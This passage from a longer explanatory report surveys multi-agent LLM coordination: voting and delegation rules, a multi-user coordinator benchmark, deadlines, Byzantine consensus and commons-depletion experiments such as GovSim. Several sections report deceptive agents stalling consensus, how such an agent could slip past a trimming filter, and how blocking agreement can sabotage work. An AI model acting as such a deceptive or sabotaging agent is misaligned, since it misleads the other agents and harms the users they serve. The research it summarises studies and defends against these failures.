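Under liquid delegation, each agent can cast its own vote or transfer it to another agent, which can pass it on. An agent can take its vote back if it loses confidence in its delegate. It can also choose different delegates for different subjects, such as memory limits and security.

Transferring votes to more expert agents uses their expertise, but it can concentrate votes too much. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and eight others are right 70% of the time, all independently. A direct majority vote is right 91% of the time, but if everyone transfers their vote to the best agent, the group is right only 80% of the time. If the best agent were right 95% of the time, the group would do better by transferring every vote, because a direct majority would be right only 94% of the time. Transfers can also form a loop, such as when three agents pass their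 votes to one another and nobody casts them. A program can detect loops and return the votes.

### Users who launch copies

Software agents are easy to copy, so under a rule of one vote per agent, users can gain votes by launching more agents. They can gain places in the same way. If group C's user copies its single agent once, the groups have five, three and two agents, and D'Hondt gives them 3, 2 and 1 places instead of 4, 2 and 0, so group C's original job now runs. Every user has this incentive, and if they all act on it, they may end up with their old shares and a larger computing bill.

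Economists and computer scientists studied the problem before language models existed, because people can vote repeatedly online under false names. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a vote between two options in which one voter prefers A and two prefer B. The first voter can win by voting under three names. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using more than one name.

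One false-name-proof rule for two options chooses an option if all the votes support it and otherwise flips a coin. A single opposing vote forces the coin flip, and further votes change nothing. But if 100 voters prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, this rule is in a sense the best possible of its kind.

With more options, the limits are tighter still. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considered rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or by staying away. He proved that every such rule works like this:

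1. With some fixed probability, which can be zero, it picks an option at random and ignores the votes.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random.
3. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a coin flip decides.

Suppose all nine agents think group A's jobs should start first. Even if the rule never ignores the votes, A wins only two times in three, because the rule sometimes draws B and C. When the groups disagree about every pair, as in the ballots with groups of four, three and two, each option wins a third of the time and the votes have no effect.

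*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that, when voters have strict preferences, a rule that doesn't use chance cannot treat all options equally while also preventing agents from gaining by voting through copies or by abstaining. A rule could instead give one option priority, for example by keeping the current schedule unless every vote favours a change. Agents would gain nothing by adding copies, but any one agent could block every change.

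Charging for votes helps in some cases. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) found in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that if extra votes cost something, the best false-name-proof rule becomes almost certain to choose the majority's option as the number of voters grows. The chance stays relatively low if the rule must also withstand voters who share the cost of extra votes, which users with the same interest could easily do by paying for copies together.

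Counting users instead of agents removes the reward for copying agents, if someone can check which user each agent belongs to. Limits on accounts per internet address are unreliable because many users can share one address, and tests that screen out computers don't help when every voter is a program. Conitzer (2007) proposed checking the identities behind only some of the votes. For example, if 500 votes support one plan and 20 support another, proof that 21 of the 500 come from different users would show that more users support the first plan, as long as no user votes for both.

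Counting users doesn't make their agents' judgements independent, since nine users may all rely on the same model. It also gives a user with one job the same weight as a user with fifty. When all the agents work towards one goal, copying an agent is no longer a form of cheating.

### One agent for users of different authority

Some organisations don't want users to have equal votes. A company may want a director's instruction to override an engineer's, however many engineers disagree. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a coordinator can follow such a rule. Its benchmark, MUSES-Bench, also tests whether the coordinator protects confidential information and can schedule meetings.

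In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models, while an engineer wants to continue and write about it on a personal blog. The coordinator has to decide which requests to accept. Its F₁ score is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number it accepted and the number it should have accepted. If it should have accepted four requests but accepted five, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or 67%.

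Gemini 3 Pro scored 97%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close behind. GPT-5.2 scored only 57%, largely because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have accepted. In a separate test of four models, job titles influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy in carrying out requests fell by 6.7 percentage points when the instructions gave the highest authority to the most junior title. The other three models' results barely changed.

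Models generally carried out requests less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94% to 87%. But the disagreement may not explain the whole drop. When Yang and colleagues gave four models only the requests from the users with the most authority, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B improved, GPT-5.2 stayed about the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. For the last two, the requests may have been harder in the scenarios where users disagreed.

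In *ORG-AGENT*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the coordinator by giving it a fixed procedure. The coordinator splits the users' requests into small tasks, works out which depend on others, and carries them out in an order that follows those dependencies, recording what it learns along the way. They compared this coordinator with a plain one on 1,183 MUSES-Bench scenarios.

| Model and coordinator | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
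|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 63 | 59 | 97 | 65 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ORG-AGENT | 74 | 73 | 98 | 57 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plain | 78 | 81 | 71 | 97 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ORG-AGENT | 88 | 84 | 75 | 99 | 79 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain | 62 | 63 | 64 | 91 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B, ORG-AGENT | 65 | 82 | 47 | 98 | 52 |

The average score rose for all three models, but Qwen3-32B became much worse at protecting information. The order of the tasks contributed little. Removing the dependencies between tasks lowered GPT-4o-mini's average by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.3 points for removing the memory and search tools.

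Meetings were harder to schedule for larger groups. With GPT-4o-mini, each additional user lowered the plain coordinator's success rate by about 4.6 percentage points and ORG-AGENT's by 1.7. At those rates, going from two users to ten lowers success by about 37 points for the plain coordinator and 13 for ORG-AGENT.

A delegate can make the coordinator's work easier. Yang and colleagues repeated some of the meeting tests with one organiser, who answered for all the participants from their calendars. With the same participants and constraints, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 63% to 94% when all the availability was known from the start. The organiser had accurate calendars and no interests of its own, so these results show the benefit of having fewer speakers under favourable conditions. The gain could be smaller if a delegate had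 to learn what its group wanted or bargain on its behalf.

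## Deciding before a deadline

Discussion can bring out facts that no single agent has, but it delays the decision and uses tokens that the jobs may need. If the nine agents are still talking when the night's run begins, even an excellent plan will come too late to use. Software releases and clinic hours set similar deadlines. The same arithmetic gives the amount of discussion that fits before the deadline, whether the agents share a goal or act for different users. But when users compete, some may do better if time runs out before the agents decide.

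### How many rounds fit

One all-to-all round among nine agents takes 72 messages, counting each reader separately. A round through a lead takes 16, because the other eight agents each send the lead a report and get a reply. For *n* agents, the totals are *n*(*n* − 1) and 2(*n* − 1), so doubling the team roughly quadruples the first total and doubles the second.

The number of rounds that fit before a deadline also depends on how long the agents need to carry out the decision:

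Rounds = (time left − time to act) ÷ time per round, rounded down

Suppose the agents start talking ten minutes before the run and need two minutes to submit their jobs. That leaves 480 seconds for discussion. Each message takes 20 seconds to write, and reading takes almost no time.

| Arrangement | Messages per round | Time per round | Rounds that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to all, speaking in turn | 72 | 180 seconds | 2 |
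| All to all, writing at the same time | 72 | 20 seconds | 24 |
| Through a lead | 16 | 40 seconds | 12 |

Agents that speak in turn would plan three rounds if they forgot to set aside time to submit their jobs. The third round would end one minute before the run, but submitting the jobs takes two minutes.

Having all the agents write at the same time allows the most rounds, but it also requires the most reading. Suppose each message is 200 tokens long, and after every round each agent rereads all the messages it has received. Over 24 rounds, the nine agents read 4.3 million tokens in eight minutes, or 540,000 a minute, which exceeds the limit of 400,000 in the computing scenario by Paliskara and colleagues. Twelve rounds through a lead agent need only about 250,000 tokens in total. Extra rounds may not help anyway, since Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as they added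 them.

### A team and a single agent on the same budget

A team of agents may do better than a single agent only because it used more computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, Stanford, 2026) compared the two on questions that required several steps of reasoning about facts. Both had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes to reason before it answers, and a team had to divide that budget among its members.

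They tested five kinds of team, three of which appear in the table. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, agents worked through them one after another, and a final agent combined the results. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other. In the third team, four agents worked in parallel. Two tried to solve the question, one collected facts and one looked for pitfalls. The scores are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

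| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Four parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The teams outperformed the single agent only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully. With larger budgets, the single agent did better on average, though its lead over some teams shrank to almost nothing at 10,000 tokens.

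Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Everything one team member passes to another comes from the question and context that a single agent already has, so a message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument applies only if the single agent makes full use of its context. When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team did better.

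The comparison favored teams in one respect, because the token budget excluded prompts and so didn't count the messages agents read from each other. Working in parallel could help teams when time is scarcer than tokens, but it offered little benefit on these questions. Four parallel agents sharing 10,000 tokens had 2,500 each, so they could finish sooner than one agent that used all 10,000. The team scored 42.3%, but a single agent with only 2,000 tokens scored 42.1%. Parallel work could help more on tasks too long for one agent to finish in time.

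### When to stop collecting opinions

A team with a shared goal doesn't have to hear every member before it decides. Suppose the agents say, one at a time, whether they think a job will fit in the machine's memory. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the team stops as soon as one answer leads by two votes.

The opinions can be taken in pairs. Both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out and the score is level again. The team stops at the first pair that agrees, so the probability that it stops at the right answer is

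0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%

A pair agrees with probability 0.58, so the team needs 1/0.58 = 1.72 pairs on average, or 3.4 opinions. If each agent is right with probability *p* and the team stops at a lead of *k*, its accuracy is *pᵏ* ÷ (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*). A lead of three gives 93% accuracy and takes 6.4 opinions on average.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average number of opinions | Most opinions needed |
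|---|---|---|---|
| One opinion | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Lead of two | 84% | 3.4 | No limit |
| Lead of three | 93% | 6.4 | No limit |
| Lead of three, or the majority after nine opinions | 89% | 5.6 | 9 |
| First answer with three supporters | 84% | 3.9 | 5 |
| First answer with five supporters | 90% | 6.9 | 9 |
| Majority of all nine | 90% | 9 | 9 |

A team of nine agents choosing between two answers can stop as soon as one answer has five supporters. The result is always the same as that of a full vote, because the remaining agents can no longer change the majority, and the team needs about two fewer opinions on average. Waiting until one answer leads by three can take much longer. In 16% of cases, neither answer has that lead after all nine opinions, so the team needs a fallback such as a simple majority.

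How long to keep collecting opinions depends on the value of a right answer. Waiting for a lead of two instead of deciding on one opinion adds 14 percentage points of accuracy and takes 2.4 more opinions. This is worthwhile if being right is worth more than about 17 times the resources one opinion uses. Waiting for a lead of three instead of two is worthwhile only if being right is worth more than about 36 times those resources.

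One anecdote, from a trial in the video game Minecraft, concerns a decision that didn't justify the time spent discussing it. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents that had three hours to build "a thriving civilization" and sent about 5,900 messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* quotes the researchers as saying that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing an operator to apply one piece of fertiliser to one wheat block. The trial was a single run with a single model, as Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* points out.

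The figures in the table hold only if the agents form their opinions independently. If all the agents copy one answer half the time, as in the earlier jury example, stopping at a lead of two gives only 77% accuracy, and stopping at a lead of three gives 81%. Stopping early also saves no time if all nine agents answer at once. If they answer at different speeds, the fastest agents decide the result, and they may be the ones that checked least.

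### Quorums in honeybees and robot swarms

Honeybees use a stopping rule of this kind when a swarm needs a new home. Scouts inspect possible sites, then return to the swarm and dance to advertise them, dancing more for better sites. Other scouts follow the dances and inspect the sites themselves. When a scout meets enough others at one site, it returns and makes a piping sound that prepares the swarm to fly.

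The biologists Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested whether scouts respond to the number of bees at a site or to agreement among the dancers. They put five good nest boxes close together instead of providing just one, so the scouts spread over five entrances. The dances still pointed to the same place, but the piping started later. The bees therefore seem to wait for a quorum at the site, and the swarm can leave before every dancer agrees.

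Engineers have used the same idea in robot swarms. Each robot counts how many of the robots it meets favour the same option and commits once the count passes a threshold, so no robot has to collect everyone's vote. A higher threshold makes the decision slower but more reliable. In the table, requiring five supporters instead of three raises accuracy from 84% to 90%.

A bee that follows a dance still inspects the site before it joins the quorum there. Language-model agents could do the same by checking a claim before they support it. Otherwise, five agents may form a quorum based on evidence from only one of them.

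### Agents that do not answer

If a decision requires unanimity, one silent agent can block it. Suppose each of nine agents answers in time with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All nine answer in time in only 63% of cases, while at least five do so in more than 99.99%. With a majority quorum of five, the group can still decide when four agents are silent, but the remaining five must then all agree.

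A smaller quorum would let the group decide when fewer agents respond, but it could produce two conflicting decisions. With a quorum of four, four agents could commit to one plan and another four to a different one. Any two groups of five out of nine share at least one member, so two plans can't both reach a quorum of five if each agent supports only one.

The harder problem is that a silent agent may only be slow. The others may wait forever for its answer, or go ahead just before it arrives. In 1985, the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson studied this problem, assuming that messages can take any length of time and that one agent may stop without warning. They proved that no procedure without randomness can guarantee that the working agents will always finish and always reach the same decision, unless the result is fixed in advance. Messages can arrive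 in an order that keeps two results possible indefinitely.

The theorem shows that such delays are possible, not that they are likely, and real systems work around it with timeouts. If an agent stays silent for a set time, the others treat it as absent. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft use timeouts to replace a silent lead or start a new attempt, but still require a majority to commit to a decision. If the old lead was only slow, replacing it wastes time but can't produce two conflicting decisions. The agents eventually finish if messages start arriving quickly enough. But the night's run starts at a fixed time, so they also need a plan in case they haven't decided by then.

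### Agents that deceive

A faulty agent can do more damage by answering falsely than by staying silent. For example, it might tell one member that it accepts a plan and another that it refuses. Researchers call such an agent Byzantine, after a thought experiment about generals who must agree on an attack even though some may be traitors.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical condition. If *f* of *n* agents may behave arbitrarily, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists only if

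*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A team of nine agents can tolerate two deceptive members but not three, which would require at least ten agents. Exact agreement also takes at least one more round of messages than there are deceptive agents, so two deceptive agents require at least three rounds.

The case where messages can be late helps explain why fewer than a third of the agents can be faulty. A team of nine that allows for two faulty agents can't wait for more than seven answers, since two may never come. But the two missing agents might be honest and slow, and two of the seven answers might be false, which would still leave a majority of five honest answers. If the team allowed for three faulty agents, it could wait for only six answers, and half of those could be false, leaving no honest majority.

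Some designs for language-model agents try to limit deception by giving more weight to confident answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises one such design for relying on agents' self-reported confidence, since a deceptive agent can claim to be certain. The paper proposes that the receiving agents estimate the confidence instead. It also warns that a team with a lead can lose a lot of time if several leads in a row are faulty, because the team must elect a new one each time.

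### Language models often fail to agree in time

The classical condition shows when a suitable procedure exists, but agents that simply talk may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had to agree on one of these numbers and had no reason to prefer any of them. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short reason, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

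Only 41.6% of 600 runs without deceptive agents ended in valid agreement. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 67.4% of runs and groups of the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of 16. The agents could have agreed after one exchange by all adopting the lowest number, but they had no agreed rule of this kind, so each had to guess how the others would move.

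The 14B groups also took about twice as long to agree when the instructions mentioned that deceptive agents might be present, and they succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four deceptive agents to groups of eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number. Even one deceptive agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement. Most failed runs timed out, and few stopped at an invalid result. The stopping rule may have contributed to the timeouts. With four deceptive agents, a group had 12 members and needed eight votes to stop, so all eight honest agents had to vote to stop unless a deceptive one did too.

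Anand and Pappas tested a simple remedy on a similar game with 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. In each round, a program sorted the proposals and removed the *f* lowest and the *f* highest before an agent saw them. Suppose seven honest agents estimate that a job will take 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 minutes, and two deceptive agents both say 50. The average is 27.4. Removing the two lowest and two highest estimates lowers it to 22.

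In the main test, with 30 runs for each number of deceptive agents, the filter raised the agreement rate to about 100%. The table shows a smaller test of groups without the filter, with ten runs in each cell. More rounds did not reliably help these groups.

| Rounds allowed | No deceptive agents | Two | Six | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

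With the filter, the groups had already agreed by the tenth round. The filter helped even when every agent was honest. In another set of ten runs, removing the six lowest and six highest proposals raised agreement from 60% to 100%, probably because the remaining numbers were closer together.

The deceptive agents in this experiment proposed numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals. The filter also needs answers that can be sorted, so it could handle estimates of running time but not a choice between whole schedules. Both experiments used small models, so it is unclear how often stronger ones would agree.

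### Negotiating against the clock

Rounds are easy to count, but many real deadlines are set in clock time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) studied such deadlines with two agents, one representing a hiring manager and the other a job candidate. They negotiated a package that included salary, a signing bonus, vacation and a start date. Each agent knew only its own payoffs, and some trades could benefit both sides.

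The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. In one version, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, every message they received also stated how many seconds were left. The table shows how many of the 300 negotiations in each version ended in a deal.

| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown at every turn |
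|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents made nearly the same offers with and without the countdown, but their odds of accepting an offer of the same value were more than six times higher with it. The countdown clearly helped in five of the ten configurations tested. Reasoning could be a handicap, since Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and ran out of time after very few turns.

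The agents negotiated well when the limit was a number of turns. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when given five to nine turns, and in 99% when given five. When the agents instead had a time limit and learned it only once, their negotiations averaged 6.7 messages. The agents with a time limit therefore had enough turns to make a deal, but did not act as if any turn might be the last.

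Not knowing how much time was left explains only part of this. Agents made more deals when they were repeatedly told that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency than when they were given the exact countdown. Telling agents to track the time themselves raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, but that of GPT-5-mini fell slightly, from 16.3% to 14.3%. Some agents may know that time is short but still not make concessions.

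A program could use the formula for rounds to tell agents how many turns remain instead of how many seconds. The results suggest that this would help, though Sehgal and colleagues caution that a turn limit changes more than the unit of time. For example, agents no longer lose time by writing long messages. The study also did not test people under the same conditions. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people's concessions increased and their agreements clustered near deadlines.

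### The default action

If the agents don't agree by the deadline, the machine still either runs something or sits idle. In the procedure by Wang and colleagues, a group that reaches its turn limit makes no decision. A team can instead choose a default action in advance, such as running the lead's latest plan or the plan with the most support so far. For agents that share a goal, the best default is the one with the lowest expected loss.

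The same calculation applies to a single agent that never receives the final plan. Suppose six of the nine agents have a place and the ninth hasn't been told whether it is one of them. With probability 2/3 it has a place, and waiting leaves the machine one job short. With probability 1/3 it has none, and submitting gives the machine seven jobs. If an overloaded machine finishes only three jobs instead of six, waiting loses 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 jobs on average and submitting loses 1/3 × 3 = 1 job, so waiting is the better default. If an overloaded machine still finishes six jobs, submitting loses none and is better. But when the agents have different users, a user with an unreliable connection keeps losing places if the default is to wait.

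Defaults also affect what agents with different users can demand from each other. Suppose two users with equal bargaining power are dividing six places, and each place is worth the same to both. In Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, each user gets what the default would provide plus half of what an agreement adds.

| Default if they don't agree | First user's places by default | Second user's places by default | Places after an agreement |
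|---|---|---|---|
| The machine stands idle | 0 | 0 | 3 and 3 |
| The first user keeps four reserved places, and two stay empty | 4 | 0 | 5 and 1 |
| Last night's schedule runs again | 4 | 2 | 4 and 2 |

Leaving the machine idle gives both users nothing, which favours the one who can wait. If the first user's jobs are due next week and the second user's are due in the morning, the first can hold out for more than three of the six places. Repeating last night's schedule favours whoever did well last night, and that user's agent can keep the advantage by talking until time runs out. A random draw removes that advantage but ignores which jobs are urgent.

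A harsh default can encourage honest agents to compromise, but it also rewards sabotage. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, the deceptive agents succeeded mostly by preventing agreement, not by getting the group to accept a bad number. If the machine stood idle after every failed negotiation, an agent that wanted to stop the night's work would only have to prevent agreement until the deadline.

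## Drawing on a resource that renews itself

Taking too much from a renewable stock today leaves less to take later, whereas the capacity of the nine agents' machine resets every night. In the experiments below, each agent looks after its own income or supply, as agents with different users would, although the agents in most groups all run on the same model.

### How a stock runs down

Suppose five agents fish in the lake described earlier, whose stock doubles each month up to 100 tons.

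| Month | Stock if each takes 10 tons | Left after fishing | Stock if each takes 12 tons | Left after fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

At 12 tons each, the agents get a full catch for two months, but in the third they try to take 60 tons and only 40 are left. If they take all of it, they have caught 160 tons in three months, ten more than a group whose agents took 10 tons each a month. But the lake is now empty, while the restrained group can catch another 50 tons every month. Comparing the two groups' catches after only three months would therefore make overfishing look like the better strategy.

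In this lake, growth continues at full speed until it hits the limit. Biologists often use a smoother rule, logistic regrowth. If *S* is the current stock, *K* the largest possible stock and *r* the growth rate, the amount that regrows in one period is

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

The stock regrows slowly when it is small, because there is little to grow from, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room left. Regrowth is zero at *S* = 0 and *S* = *K*, and it peaks halfway, at *S* = *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. Agents can take at most this peak amount every period without running the stock down.

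For example, an energy reserve that holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and has a growth rate of 0.611 regrows as follows:

| Energy in the reserve (kWh) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regrowth in one day (kWh)** | 0 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 0 |

If the agents draw 11 kWh every night, they take more than the reserve can regrow at any level. Starting from 30 kWh, the reserve shrinks by about 2 kWh on the first night. The losses then grow because regrowth slows as the reserve shrinks, and the reserve runs out on the tenth night.

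Drawing less than the peak is not always safe either. With a draw of 8 kWh a night, a reserve that starts above about 19 kWh settles near 41, but one that starts below 19 runs empty. Agents that have depleted a stock may therefore have to cut their use well below the level that was once sustainable.

### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

An agent may take too much even if it understands all this. Suppose one of the five agents takes 12 tons of fish while the others each take 10. The lake then refills to 96 tons instead of 100. The agent has gained two tons, and its share of the four-ton loss is only 0.8 tons. If all five agents follow this reasoning, the lake refills to only 80 tons, a loss of four tons per agent.

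The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this argument famous in 1968 with the example of herders who keep adding animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 that ruin is not inevitable. As Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Draining the Energy Commons*, she and her colleagues showed that communities can sustain shared resources by monitoring use, punishing repeat violations more severely than first ones, and making rules at several levels.

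Both accounts can be right, because Hardin's herders have open access to the pasture and Ostrom's communities restrict access to their shared resources. Most of the experiments below are closer to Hardin's case. They test whether agents restrain themselves without the quotas, sanctions and contracts discussed in a later section.

### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version they fish in the 100-ton lake. In the other two they graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river, with the same arithmetic. Each month has four steps:

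1. Every agent privately decides how much to take.
2. The simulation reveals what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the situation freely.
4. The remaining stock doubles, up to the limit. If fewer than five units remain, the stock never recovers.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and each model had five runs in each version. GPT-4o groups preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus groups in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo groups in 40%, Qwen-110B groups in 20% and GPT-4 groups in 7%. Groups on the other models in the main comparison never preserved it for the full year. These are all older models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

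Discussion helped groups run by the four most successful models. When Piatti and colleagues removed it, overuse in these groups rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. But the first discussion comes after the first harvest, so it can't help a group that empties the lake in that harvest. Newcomers could also undermine an agreement. When a selfish agent joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

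Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink the next month. Groups given this sentence lasted about four months longer on average.

This result is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than it seems, because the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which a program had calculated. That number may have helped them more than the moral question did. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest on their own, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

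### The 2025 reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per set-up and added newer models. The table shows how many months groups lasted on average, with and without the extra sentence.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
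| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 1 | 1 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons in the first month, one-fifth of the fish in the lake. This divided the fish equally but left none to reproduce. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept the fish population alive but caught only 59% of what they could have taken sustainably. The added sentence raised this to 97%.

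Curvo and colleagues then reversed the story without changing the mathematics. The agents shared a house in which trash piled up, and they had to spend time removing it. Eight of 11 models lasted the full 12 months in every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishing version. The researchers suggest that the models treated avoiding a loss differently from making a gain. Some groups also discussed taking turns with the trash, as people do with household chores, but never discussed taking turns at fishing.

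How long mixed groups lasted depended on how many agents overfished at the start. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 12 months in all three runs, and the GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch after the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the full year, and with three, the fish stock collapsed after a month. A capable majority was not always enough, since four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

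### Four agents and an energy reserve

The GovSim agents could talk after each harvest, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied agents that had to share a renewable stock without any communication. Four agents each managed the electricity of a participant that both produced and used power. Each participant had 7.25 kWh to spare every day and needed 10 kWh every night, though it could switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand. If it stored its whole surplus in its own battery, it would normally still be 2.75 kWh short, which adds up to 11 kWh a night across all four.

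They also shared a reserve that held up to 60 kWh and started at 30 kWh. It followed the logistic rule. During the day, an agent could store its surplus or contribute some of it to the reserve. At night, it could switch off flexible demand and request energy from the reserve. If requests exceeded what was left, every agent received the same fraction of its request and bought the rest from the grid at a high price. Heavy use also slightly reduced the reserve's capacity.

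The agents saw the reserve's current level and that day's expected inflow, but not one another's requests or any record of earlier rounds. Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this. All four agents in a run used the same model, and each model had ten runs per condition.

The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh a day and varied only the growth rate. Peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day, which made demand 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak regrowth. Regrowth peaks when the reserve is at half of capacity, so they measured depletion with the reserve gap, the average shortfall below that level. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half of capacity and 1 if it is always empty. The last column shows the scarcest condition repeated with the models set to reason at greater length.

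| Model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

All three models depleted the reserve once demand exceeded peak regrowth. When demand was 1.2 times peak regrowth, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs with less reasoning, on average for the first time between rounds 14 and 20. The agents bought more than 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the runs, so they were paying for their earlier use of the reserve. More reasoning helped Gemini a lot, but the small changes for the other two models could be due to chance.

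### Whether the agents could have avoided it

Even at the highest scarcity, the agents together had to save only about 1.8 kWh a night to match peak regrowth. That is less than half a kWh each, out of the 3 kWh that each could switch off.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this with a planner, a program that chose one policy for all four agents to give the group the best service over time. The planner kept the reserve gap at zero in all four conditions. A second program let each simulated agent pursue only its own service. When each round counted 95% as much as the one before, these selfish agents still preserved the reserve. At 90%, they depleted it, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions.

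The language models' gaps resembled those of selfish agents with a weight of 90% to 92%, so the researchers describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers. They stress that this describes only the outcome, not how the models reason.

A much simpler rule fits Grok's results just as well. Under this rule, every agent stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off, contributes nothing and requests whatever it still lacks. The study's equations then give gaps of 0.356 and 0.582, the same as the selfish benchmark at 90% and almost the same as Grok's 0.355 and 0.576. Grok's agents may therefore have just covered each night's shortfall without ever weighing the present against the future.

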